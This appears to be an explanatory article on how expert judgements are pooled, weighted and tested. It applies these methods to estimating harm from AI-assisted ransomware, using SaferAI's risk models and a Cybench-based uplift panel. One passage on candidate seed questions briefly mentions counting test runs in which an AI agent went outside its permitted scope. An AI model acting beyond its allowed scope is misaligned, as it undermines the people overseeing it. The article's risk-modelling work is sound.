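If three experts put the chance of a successful break-in at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 3.7% and the median is 1%. A third option is to multiply the three odds together, take the cube root, and convert the result back to a probability. This method, the geometric mean of the odds, also gives about 1%. The choice of rule therefore changes the panel's answer almost fourfold.

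The arithmetic mean is the right rule if one of the experts is correct and each is equally likely to be that one. The rate is then equally likely to be 0.1%, 1%, or 10%. Over a thousand attempts, the expected number of break-ins is 37, and 33 of those come from the possibility that the highest answer is correct. A company deciding how much insurance to buy should care about that possibility even if it thinks 1% is more likely.

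The geometric mean of odds treats the experts' answers as noisy estimates of a single true value, with errors as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, averages treatment effects on a log scale for a similar reason. If one trial finds that a treatment halves the odds of an outcome and another finds that it doubles them, the sensible average is no effect, or an odds ratio of 1, but the arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25.

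The median relies least on the exact numbers because it depends only on the middle answer. Changing one answer at a time shows how differently the rules for combining answers respond.

| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 30.4% | 1% | 4.3% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.2% |

An extremely low answer hardly changes the arithmetic mean but lowers the geometric mean of odds about fivefold, and a single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. Analysts often replace zeros with a small number for technical reasons. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, used values such as 0.00001 or 0.001, depending on whether the zero was a lower limit, a best guess or an upper limit. This arbitrary replacement has little effect on an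 arithmetic mean but can largely determine a geometric one.

Whether one high answer should dominate depends on the reason for it. If the expert who said 10% has watched a similar attack succeed and the others haven't, the panel should probably move most of the way to 10%, further than any of these rules would move it. If the expert misplaced a decimal point or counted failed attempts, the answer should get no weight. The panel can find out the reason in the discussion between rounds. Murray and colleagues show their panellists the median at that stage, to limit the effect of outliers on the feedback.

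All three rules also give a result between the lowest and highest answers, which can be wrong when experts hold different evidence. Suppose everyone starts from a probability of 1%, and two experts each find separate evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. Each now answers about 9%, so any average of their answers is also about 9%. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 100 and arrive at about 50%. A panel without a base rate can't do this calculation because it has no agreed starting probability.

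Hemming and colleagues point out in their work on weighting that analysts rarely have any validation to support their choice among such averages. It would be easy to report the result under two or three rules, which would show whether the choice changes the decision. If it does, the reader should know.

### Averaging whole distributions

Pooling gets harder when each expert supplies an interval as well as a best guess. Suppose one expert's 90% interval runs from 1% to 3% and another's runs from 11% to 13%. One method, called quantile averaging, is to average the two lower ends and the two upper ends. These ends are quantiles, the values with 5% and 95% of the probability below them. The result is an interval from 6% to 8%, which both experts consider almost certainly wrong.

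The analyst can instead average the distributions, taking the mean of the two experts' probabilities for each possible rate. The result has two peaks, one around 2% and one around 12%. If each expert's distribution is a bell curve, the pooled 90% interval runs from 1.2% to 12.8%.

The variance of this pooled distribution is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. It includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts, while quantile averaging leaves the disagreement out. Recruiting more experts of the same kind narrows the confidence interval of the panel mean but doesn't narrow the pooled distribution.

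Hemming and colleagues compared the two methods on the Great Barrier Reef panel's final answers. The typical group's 90% intervals contained the truth for 10 of the 13 questions with quantile averaging and for 11 with averaged distributions. The second result is closer to 90%, but the intervals were also wider. The difference is only one question, though the paper cites two earlier studies that also found quantile averaging to be more overconfident.

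On the Australian defence panel, averaging the distributions had a much larger effect. Individual experts' 90% intervals contained the true answer 36% of the time, but the intervals from the equal-weight pool of nine experts contained it on 13 of the 14 test questions (93%). The pooled intervals were about twice as wide as a typical expert's. Giving more weight to the experts who did best on those questions narrowed the pool's intervals without making them less reliable.

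### From intervals to a risk model

A risk model breaks a harmful event into quantities that experts can estimate separately, such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. To combine the estimates, the analyst first turns each interval into a probability distribution.

For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which lies entirely between 0 and 1 and has a density proportional to *p*^(*α*−1) (1 − *p*)^(*β*−1). A computer searches for the *α* and *β* that best match the expert's answers. For example, if an expert is 90% sure that a success rate lies between 0.9% and 11.6%, Beta(2, 38) fits almost exactly. This is equivalent to having seen two successes in 40 imaginary attempts, and the analyst can later add real successes and failures to the imaginary ones, as with the gamma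 distribution for events per year.

The phrase "best guess" is also ambiguous. In the fitted Beta(2, 38), the most likely value is 2.6%, the median is 4.3%, and the mean is 5%. Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the most likely value, while the organisers of the Australian panel told their experts that they would treat it as the median. These values can differ a lot for a rare event, so organisers need to tell experts which one they want.

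Quantities such as the number of attacks can exceed 1. For these, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*, with a most likely value *m* and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. With a minimum of 5 attacks a year, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 95, the mean is 30. The expert's lowest and highest values are usually not absolute limits, so Murray and colleagues use a computer to find the *a* and *b* that fit the expert's stated confidence.

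Multiplying the most likely values gives 20 attacks × 2.6%, or about 0.5 successful attacks a year. If the two quantities are independent, the expected number is the product of the means, 30 × 5%, or 1.5 a year. The first figure is almost three times smaller because the most likely values don't reflect the long upper tails of both distributions.

Multiplying the means gives only the average annual harm, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to get the range. The computer draws one random value from each distribution, multiplies these values to get a possible level of annual harm, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results is the model's 90% interval. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack.

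In each repetition, the computer picks one expert at random and takes every value from that expert's distributions. The combined results are then an average of the experts' whole distributions. The computer shouldn't mix experts within a repetition, because that can combine estimates in ways no expert believes. Suppose an attack has two steps that must both succeed, and one expert gives each step a 10% chance while the other gives each a 90% chance. Their chances for the whole attack are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. If the computer picked an expert separately for each step, about half the repetitions would pair a 10% chance with a 90% chance, and the average would fall to 25%.

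The simulation's interval is still narrower than the range of possible outcomes, because Murray and colleagues ask experts how uncertain they are about average values, and the simulation leaves out random variation from year to year. If the true average is 1.5 successful attacks a year and they occur independently, about 22% of years will have none and about 7% will have four or more.

The omission matters most for damage. Suppose the experts are certain, and correct, that an average attack costs $1 million. This could mean that every attack costs about $1 million, or that 99 in 100 cost almost nothing and one costs $100 million. The simulation would give the same result in both cases, although only the second includes a single attack that could bankrupt a company. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the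 harm, and recommend modelling those events separately.

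## How can estimates be tested when the true value cannot be observed?

When nobody will ever observe a rate, organisers can test an estimate of it indirectly, by scoring the people who made it on similar questions whose answers can be checked. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method based on this idea, called the classical model, in the late 1980s. Risk analysts have applied it to volcanoes, ice sheets and nuclear safety.

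Each expert answers the questions the organisers care about, plus roughly ten seed questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For every question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The true values should fall below these estimates 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively. The organisers then average the experts' distributions, weighting each expert by their results on the seed questions.

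### From ten questions to a weight

The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bands, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over ten seeds, a well-calibrated expert should on average have 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true values in the four bands. Suppose an expert's actual counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so that six of the ten true values fell outside the expert's 90% intervals. If *M* is the number of seeds, *s* the share of true values that fell in a band and *p* the share expected there, the classical model measures the mismatch as

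2*M* × the sum over the four bands of *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

For this expert it comes to 20 × (0.6 ln 6 + 0.4 ln 0.444), or about 15.0. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke's method calculates it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives about 0.002.

The best possible counts with ten seed questions are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that even these counts score only 0.83, and that the chi-square curve fits poorly with so few questions. An exact calculation would give 1 for the best counts, since nobody can do better, and about 0.0015 for 3, 2, 2 and 3. The approximation therefore matters little for bad experts, but it makes fine distinctions among good ones meaningless. Hanea and Nane describe two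 experts who gave identical answers except for four medians, which one of them got exactly right. The method puts a true value equal to the median in the band below it, so this expert's counts were 1, 6, 2 and 1, which scored 0.39 instead of 0.83.

If calibration were the only measure, experts could score well with intervals that contain the true value often enough but are too wide to be useful. The classical model therefore adds an information score, which measures how far an expert's distribution departs from a flat one. The flat distribution covers a range that includes every expert's answers and the true value, plus a margin. If *p* is the probability the expert's distribution gives to each band and *r* is that band's share of the range, the score for one question is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*), and the organisers average it over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert whose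 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one whose percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Here is how it would work for three imaginary experts.

| Expert | True values in the four bands | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
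| B | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50.1% |
| C | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 49.7% |

Expert A gets almost no credit for narrow intervals because they so often missed the true value. B and C are both acceptably calibrated, so C's narrower intervals can make up for a lower calibration score.

The method also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. With this rule, experts get the highest long-run score by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine where the cut-off should be, so the software tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keeps the one whose pooled answer does best on the seeds. Often only one or two experts are left with any weight, but the others still affect the result because their answers help set the range. Hanea and Nane report that in a study of ice sheets, removing one zero-weight expert from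 the panel cut the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. If all the experts had been well calibrated, about 95% would have had calibration scores above 0.05. Only 140 (26%) did, according to the paper's supplement, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

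The differences between experts reflected more than luck. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled each panel's answers to each question among its members, 1,000 times per study. If some experts had done worse only because they were unlucky or tired, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies.

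*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested whether good results on some seed questions predict good results on others. It set the weights with 80% of each study's seeds and scored the pooled answers on the rest. A study with ten seeds has 45 possible pairs of test questions, and the paper averaged over all of them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, with a combined score 1.44 times as high on average. In the larger set of 49 studies, they did better in 42, and the average ratio was 1.63.

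The advantage of performance weights came from narrower intervals. On the test questions, the performance-weighted pools had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss for the extra information, but overconfidence is hard to detect with only two test questions. A perfectly calibrated pool would average 0.56 on two questions. A pool whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time would still average 0.40, if its misses fell equally on both sides. If that pool were also twice as informative, its combined score (calibration multiplied by information) would be 1.4 times that of the perfectly calibrated pool. So the cross-validation shows that performance weights give narrower intervals, but it is weak evidence that those intervals are wide enough, which may matter more to someone estimating a catastrophic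 risk.

Cooke and colleagues also compared the pools' medians with the true values. Averaging the experts' whole distributions gave an error 1.46 times smaller than a simple average of their medians when the experts had equal weights, and 1.65 times smaller when they were weighted by performance. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging distributions, and the performance weights added about 13%. That figure may be too high, because they used the same seeds to set the weights and to test them.

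### The argument over small seed sets

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested whether performance weights work on questions other than the seed questions, with known answers, used to set them. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a result at least as good as which would occur by chance 21% of the time. Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants* by splitting the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half and using each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of these 26 comparisons.

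Cooke also argued that removing seed questions one at a time biases the test against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, so they receive equal weight and their pooled probability of heads is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the first expert receives four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests the pool on the tail that was removed. Removing a head shifts the weights the other way, so each test gives more weight to the expert who thought the removed outcome less likely.

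Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued more broadly that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so hard to build. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, answered that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Those data answer part of the objection by showing that some experts are consistently better at seed questions. But all the test questions in these studies were also seed questions, chosen by the same analysts, so the results can't show that the skill carries over to the questions the panel was convened to answer.

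An individual panel's weights can also be very unstable. In a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 seeds to set the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and seven of them ranged from having none of the weight to having all of it. Cooke and colleagues concede that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights. Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023), in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts' "Classical" Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, tried to stabilise the weights by moving the most uncertain ones towards the average. Their tests of whether this improved the pooled answers were inconclusive.

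More seed questions would help. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, and Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15 for a typical workshop. Hemming and colleagues, who applied the classical model to the Great Barrier Reef panel, concluded that performance weights can improve a panel's answers but that nobody can count on this in advance. It seems sensible to report the equal-weight answer alongside the performance-weighted one, because if the two differ a lot, the decision depends on how the experts answered ten or so seed questions about something else.

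### What could serve as a seed for AI?

An AI developer could run a new model on a benchmark and keep the score secret until the panel has estimated it. A testing body with results due next month could ask the panel in how many test runs an agent went outside the permitted scope. Organisers could also ask how many security incidents a company will report next quarter.

Hanea and Nane rank seeds that are predictions above questions about the past, and seeds from the same subject above those from a neighbouring one. The AI seeds above do well on the first criterion but less well on the second if the panel's real task is to estimate how often criminals with an AI model will break into company networks, because a benchmark has no criminals and usually no defenders. The number of reported incidents depends partly on how hard companies look for them, as Anthropic's searches of its own test runs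 showed, so an expert could predict it well by knowing a company's reporting habits.

AI seeds also tend to depend on one another. The calibration score assumes that each true value falls into its band independently, but if a new model is much better than expected, it will probably beat expectations on ten benchmarks at once. If all ten true values always landed in the same band, even a perfectly calibrated expert would score about 0.001 at best and look as bad as expert A. Organisers can reduce this problem by drawing seeds from different developers, kinds of task and months.

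Even a good set of seed questions is a weak test of estimates for rare, severe events. Ten questions can show that someone's 5% tails are far too thin, but not whether that person is right about one-in-a-thousand events. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that something happens less than once in a thousand times would take about 3,000 independent questions without a single such event.

The skills may also differ. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that an expert who does well on one type of task will do well on another. They cite two studies in which people who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Someone who follows benchmark scores closely can extrapolate next month's results without knowing how many criminal groups exist or what they would attack. If the organisers use benchmark seeds to weight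 the experts on every question, they may give that person most of the weight in estimating the number of attackers. In a risk model that estimates each quantity separately, they could apply those weights only to the AI model's technical success rate and weight the experts equally on the rest.

### Tests that need no outcome

Organisers can also check whether an expert's answers fit together. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a certain kind of AI incident at 2% a year, the same every year and independent of the past. The chance of at least one incident over ten years is then 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If the expert answers 5% when asked about the decade directly, at least one of the two answers must be wrong. Similarly, if an attack has three steps and the expert gives them chances of 50%, 40% and 20%, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded, the expert's estimate for the whole attack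 should be 4%.

Coherence checks, which compare an expert's answers to related questions, catch slips and experts who give much the same number whatever the question. When two answers conflict, the checks don't show which one to correct. They also miss experts who are consistently wrong. Someone who overestimates both the rate of an attack's first step and the rate of the whole attack tenfold can still pass.

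Experts can also be tested on how they respond to evidence. Suppose that, before a new model's safety evaluation, an expert gives a 20% chance that the model can carry out a certain attack unaided. The expert also thinks the model would pass a related test 80% of the time if it has the ability and 20% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise the estimate to 50% and a failure should lower it to about 6%. An expert who moves to 50% after a pass but stays at 20% after a failure is updating in only one direction. Averaged over the results this expert expects, the later estimate would be about 30% rather than the original 20%, so the expert should either start higher or lower the estimate after a failure.

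Before a developer tries a safeguard, such as the banner Anthropic tested on Claude Opus 4.7, organisers could ask experts to predict how much it will lower the rate, then compare the predictions with the result. This would test whether the experts understand what drives the rate, which is closer to the skill they need than predicting next month's benchmark score.

Other methods score panellists against one another's estimates. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock propose rewarding forecasters for predicting the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters. If the other group is trying to find the truth and has the same information, a forecaster's best guess about its answer is also their best guess about the truth. On questions with known outcomes, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy.

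Reciprocal scoring discourages laziness and exposes people who hold eccentric views without knowing the usual arguments. But it penalizes experts for using private knowledge. Suppose an expert has learned of an unpublished technique that raises an attack's chance of success from 2% to 10%. If the other group hasn't heard of it, the expert will score best by answering 2%.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, proposed in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), better rewards knowledge held by a minority of the panel. Each panellist gives an answer and also predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the panel predicted. Suppose 30% of panellists answer that a model could complete an attack, but everyone had predicted 15%. The score for that answer is ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and the score for the opposite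 answer is ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. Panellists earn a separate score for predicting the shares accurately.

The Bayesian truth serum works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do, so they expect their sincere answer to be more common than the panel predicts on average. Prelec proved that if everyone else answers truthfully, a panellist does best by answering truthfully too, provided that the panel is large and its members share the same prior beliefs.

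Prelec, Seung and McCoy later used the same idea to choose between answers, in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The people who know it is Harrisburg also know that this mistake is common, so they expect to be outnumbered. Harrisburg then gets more votes than the crowd predicted, so the method can pick it even if most people voted for Philadelphia. But if nobody on the panel knows that Harrisburg is the capital, nobody votes for it and the method cannot pick it.

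That is also why none of these tests can find an error that everyone shares. The true break-in rate could be 3% in one world and 10% in another, while the panellists in both worlds have read the same papers and give the same answers, the same predictions about each other and the same responses to hypothetical evidence. Any test that uses only what the panellists say must then give the same result in both worlds. To tell the worlds apart, the organisers need information from outside the panel that depends on the true rate.

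Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, used data from 40 panels with 698 experts to test whether experts were better calibrated when their intervals caught and missed the same true values as their colleagues' intervals. They were in panels that were accurate overall, but in inaccurate panels the experts who matched their colleagues most closely tended to be worse calibrated. The average correlation between agreement and calibration across all 40 panels was close to zero (−0.08), so agreement is a useful sign of accuracy only when the panel is already known to be good.

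### The Space Shuttle's loss rate

NASA had to estimate the rate of disaster for the Space Shuttle when it was a new machine, and those estimates could eventually be compared with actual outcomes. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones.

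Feynman checked the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a Shuttle on any launch by restating it. At that rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. This sounds absurd, but it is internally consistent. A panel made up only of managers could have given coherent answers, predicted one another's estimates well and so passed every test that doesn't require observed outcomes.

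The flight record was weak evidence at first. All 24 flights before Challenger's last one had returned safely, which favoured the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 over the engineers' 1 in 100 by only about 1.3 to 1. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, it had flown 135 times with two losses, a rate of 1 in 68. The chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights is about 24% at the engineers' rate and less than one in a million at the managers'. The complete record therefore favours the engineers' figure by more than 200,000 to 1.

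Feynman also described an estimate by the range safety officer, who started from the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so a fairer figure for mature rockets might be 1 in 50, and special care might bring it below 1 in 100. These rockets were a loose reference class for a reusable spacecraft with a crew, and the adjustments relied on judgement. The Shuttle's eventual loss rate still fell between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100, although two losses are too few to narrow the true rate beyond a range of 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

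## How have panels estimated the rate of AI-assisted cyberattacks?

Panels have no direct record of how much damage criminals will do next year with the help of language models, but they can split the question into parts and estimate some of them from the cybercrime records that police, government agencies and security companies have kept for decades. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cybercrime with biological weapons, where panels have little history to draw on. Cyberattacks are therefore a relatively easy case for expert elicitation, and Lorenz and Fritz count them among the most developed areas of AI risk modelling.

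Much of this work comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, includes its framework among the few published methods in the field. SaferAI's risk model for cyberattacks multiplies four quantities:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack.

AI could raise any of the four quantities. It might bring in less skilled attackers, let each attacker target more companies, make an attempt more likely to work, or help attackers find data worth a larger ransom. The change that access to an AI system makes is called uplift. To estimate it, analysts first need a baseline, which is the value each quantity would have with little or no use of AI.

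### A baseline from ransomware records

SaferAI's most detailed published example is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are groups of about ten criminals who copy a company's files, lock the originals and demand payment. Murray and colleagues estimated that 10 such groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives total losses of about $102 million a year.

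All four numbers are estimates rather than direct counts. Murray and colleagues calculated the number of groups from an estimated 700 "affiliates", who rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 40% of those groups attack companies of the size in the scenario. Based on published figures, they estimated that 40% of the remaining groups both copy and lock files, and that 29% of the groups that do both get in by the route in the scenario. This left about ten groups. Lower and higher guesses for the same shares gave 1 and 40.

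The number of attempts is harder to estimate because criminals rarely publicise their failures. Three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and Murray and colleagues settled on 200. The 350 figure came from records that suggested three or four successful attacks a year per affiliate. Murray and colleagues treated this as a rate per person, multiplied it by ten for the group, and divided by a success rate of roughly 10%. But most of those records count affiliates, and elsewhere in the model an affiliate is a whole group. If the rate is per group, the same calculation gives about 35 attempts a year.

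The 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the success probabilities of nine steps, from initial access to final impact, each between 50% and 90%. Small errors in these probabilities compound, so raising each by five percentage points would raise the overall chance to 11.7%.

To check their model, Murray and colleagues scaled its ransom income up to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide reportedly paid in 2024. The match is encouraging, but a model with half as many attempts and twice the success rate would have given the same total. The check also leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80% of the modeled damage.

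SaferAI also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice mistakes. Murray and colleagues planted three false figures, with false reasons, among 12 probabilities sent to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. This suggests that review can catch bad errors in the success rates. It is weaker evidence that review can catch errors in the number of attackers, because a reviewer may have no better records than the analysts.

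### From a benchmark score to a criminal's chances

The records can't show what a future AI system would add. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) describes a pilot study that tried to estimate this. The study covered one step of an attack on a large American company, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware after its deceptive email has succeeded. The organisers told the panel that a group without AI would succeed 25% of the time. This baseline was itself a judgement, made by professional forecasters in another study.

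The evidence about AI came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. Its designers recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The organisers chose five exercises, with solve times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, they asked the panel how likely the criminals would be to succeed if this were the hardest exercise their AI model could solve. The answers form a curve relating benchmark performance to the probability of success, so an analyst can look up an estimate for a new model without reconvening the panel.

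The organisers invited 20 experts, and nine attended the two-hour online workshop. Two left halfway through, so seven answered every question. The organisers excluded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood the question, which left five sets of answers for the three hardest exercises. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

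Murray and colleagues report that the panel put the chance of success at 30 to 35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. These answers are for the fourth exercise, which took the fastest human team about four hours. The second range is wide mainly because the experts' two discussion groups reached opposite conclusions. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

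| Group | Expert | First estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 55% | 60% |
| A | 3 | 40% | 55% |
| A | 4 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 5 | 35% | 33% |
| B | 7 | 32% | 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. If the organisers had convened only group A, they would have reported that AI adds about 33 points to the criminals' chances, with little disagreement. With only group B, they would have reported 8 points, with even less disagreement. The average of all five final answers is 48%, more than six points from any expert's answer.

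The groups disagreed about whether success in the exercises carries over to real attacks, so more exercises of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. Murray and colleagues instead recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI. Such a study could test group B's claim that few people know how to use a model well, although volunteers may differ from criminals.

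The wording probably caused some of the disagreement. Experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or just once. Some said that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate each time.

On the easiest exercise, the mean of the seven estimates fell from 35% to 28% between rounds, while the median stayed at 28%. One expert's revision from 75% to 30%, made without a written reason, accounts for 6.4 points of the 7.4-point drop in the mean. With a panel this small, readers could easily mistake one person's correction for a change of mind by the group.

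### Fifty estimates from each expert

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues extended the method to whole attacks in nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The panel estimated only the ransomware scenario described above. The estimates for the other eight came from language models playing the part of experts.

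Even one scenario required 50 best guesses from each expert, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. Each guess needed a range, a confidence level and reasons. The experts did this twice, with an online discussion in between. To keep the number down to 50, the organisers left out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success, because AI could hardly raise that chance.

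The experts disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the probability of completing a step. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so a step with a 60% baseline can't become more than 1.7 times as likely, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Disagreement about the quantities also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, while disagreement about the probabilities stayed about the same.

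The number of attackers also depends on factors that a hacking exercise doesn't measure. Some panellists argued that the main barrier to joining the ransomware business is the need for a reputation and sometimes a deposit, rather than technical skill. Others expected AI to help people start without joining an established gang. Some thought AI would increase the number of attempts by automating the slowest work, while others doubted that gangs would want to attract attention by attacking much more often.

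Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. Someone who has the same information as eight colleagues and still disagrees with them has reason to be less sure. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. So some experts seem to have given ranges of about the same width whether or not they were outliers. That may be overconfidence, but an expert who knew something the others didn't could reasonably have given a narrow range far from theirs.

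A few answers were odd. One expert's estimate was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same estimate at all five levels of capability, perhaps because they thought the benchmark had no bearing on that quantity. Several panellists found it hard to say what skill at hacking exercises implies about negotiating a ransom.

The questions also assumed that a model solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, which real models don't do. The study's other benchmark, BountyBench, uses vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay people who report security flaws. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues used a language model to help rank its 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI agent they knew of had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105,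 so they treated the agent as if it could solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. A panellist who thinks that solving one hard task makes an attack possible would judge the real agent quite differently from an agent that can solve only the 14 easiest.

### How doubts multiply

When a model multiplies several uncertain numbers, the result is more uncertain than any of them. The ransomware baseline of $102 million, for example, is the product of four quantities. An analyst might be 90% sure that each quantity lies between a third of its estimate and three times its estimate. If all four estimates were three times too low, the true harm would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times the baseline.

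Independent errors rarely all go in the same direction. Their variances add on a logarithmic scale, so when four equally uncertain quantities are multiplied, the combined error is √4, or 2, times as wide as the error in each. If each quantity is uncertain by a factor of three, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3², or nine. In general, if *n* quantities are each uncertain by a factor of *k*, their product is uncertain by a factor of *k*^√*n*.

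| Doubts about the four quantities | Combined factor | 90% range for annual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of three each, independent | 9 | $11 million to $920 million |
| The same, but one quantity known exactly | 6.7 | $15 million to $680 million |
| Factor of three each, all errors in the same direction | 81 | $1.3 million to $8.3 billion |

The last row is extreme, but errors could well be related when a panel estimates uplift. An expert who overrates AI will tend to overestimate the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage.

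Measuring only one of the four quantities helps little, as the second row shows. Benchmarks and uplift studies mostly inform the success rate, and knowing it exactly would reduce the total uncertainty only from a factor of nine to a factor of 6.7. The benefit is even smaller if the number of attackers is the most uncertain quantity. If that number is uncertain by a factor of ten and the others by a factor of three, the total is uncertain by a factor of 20. Measuring the success rate exactly would reduce this to 16, while counting the attackers exactly would reduce it to 6.7. Better intelligence on criminal groups might therefore improve the estimate more than better tests of AI models.

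The long upper tail also raises the average. If the errors in the first row follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, expected harm is about $250 million, or 2.4 times the central estimate, and there is about a three-quarters chance that actual harm is below that average. The human panel's results were also skewed upward. When Murray and colleagues combined the panel's ranges by simulation, the mean harm with AI was higher than three quarters of the results, so the high end contributed much of the expected harm.

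### What a chain of steps leaves out

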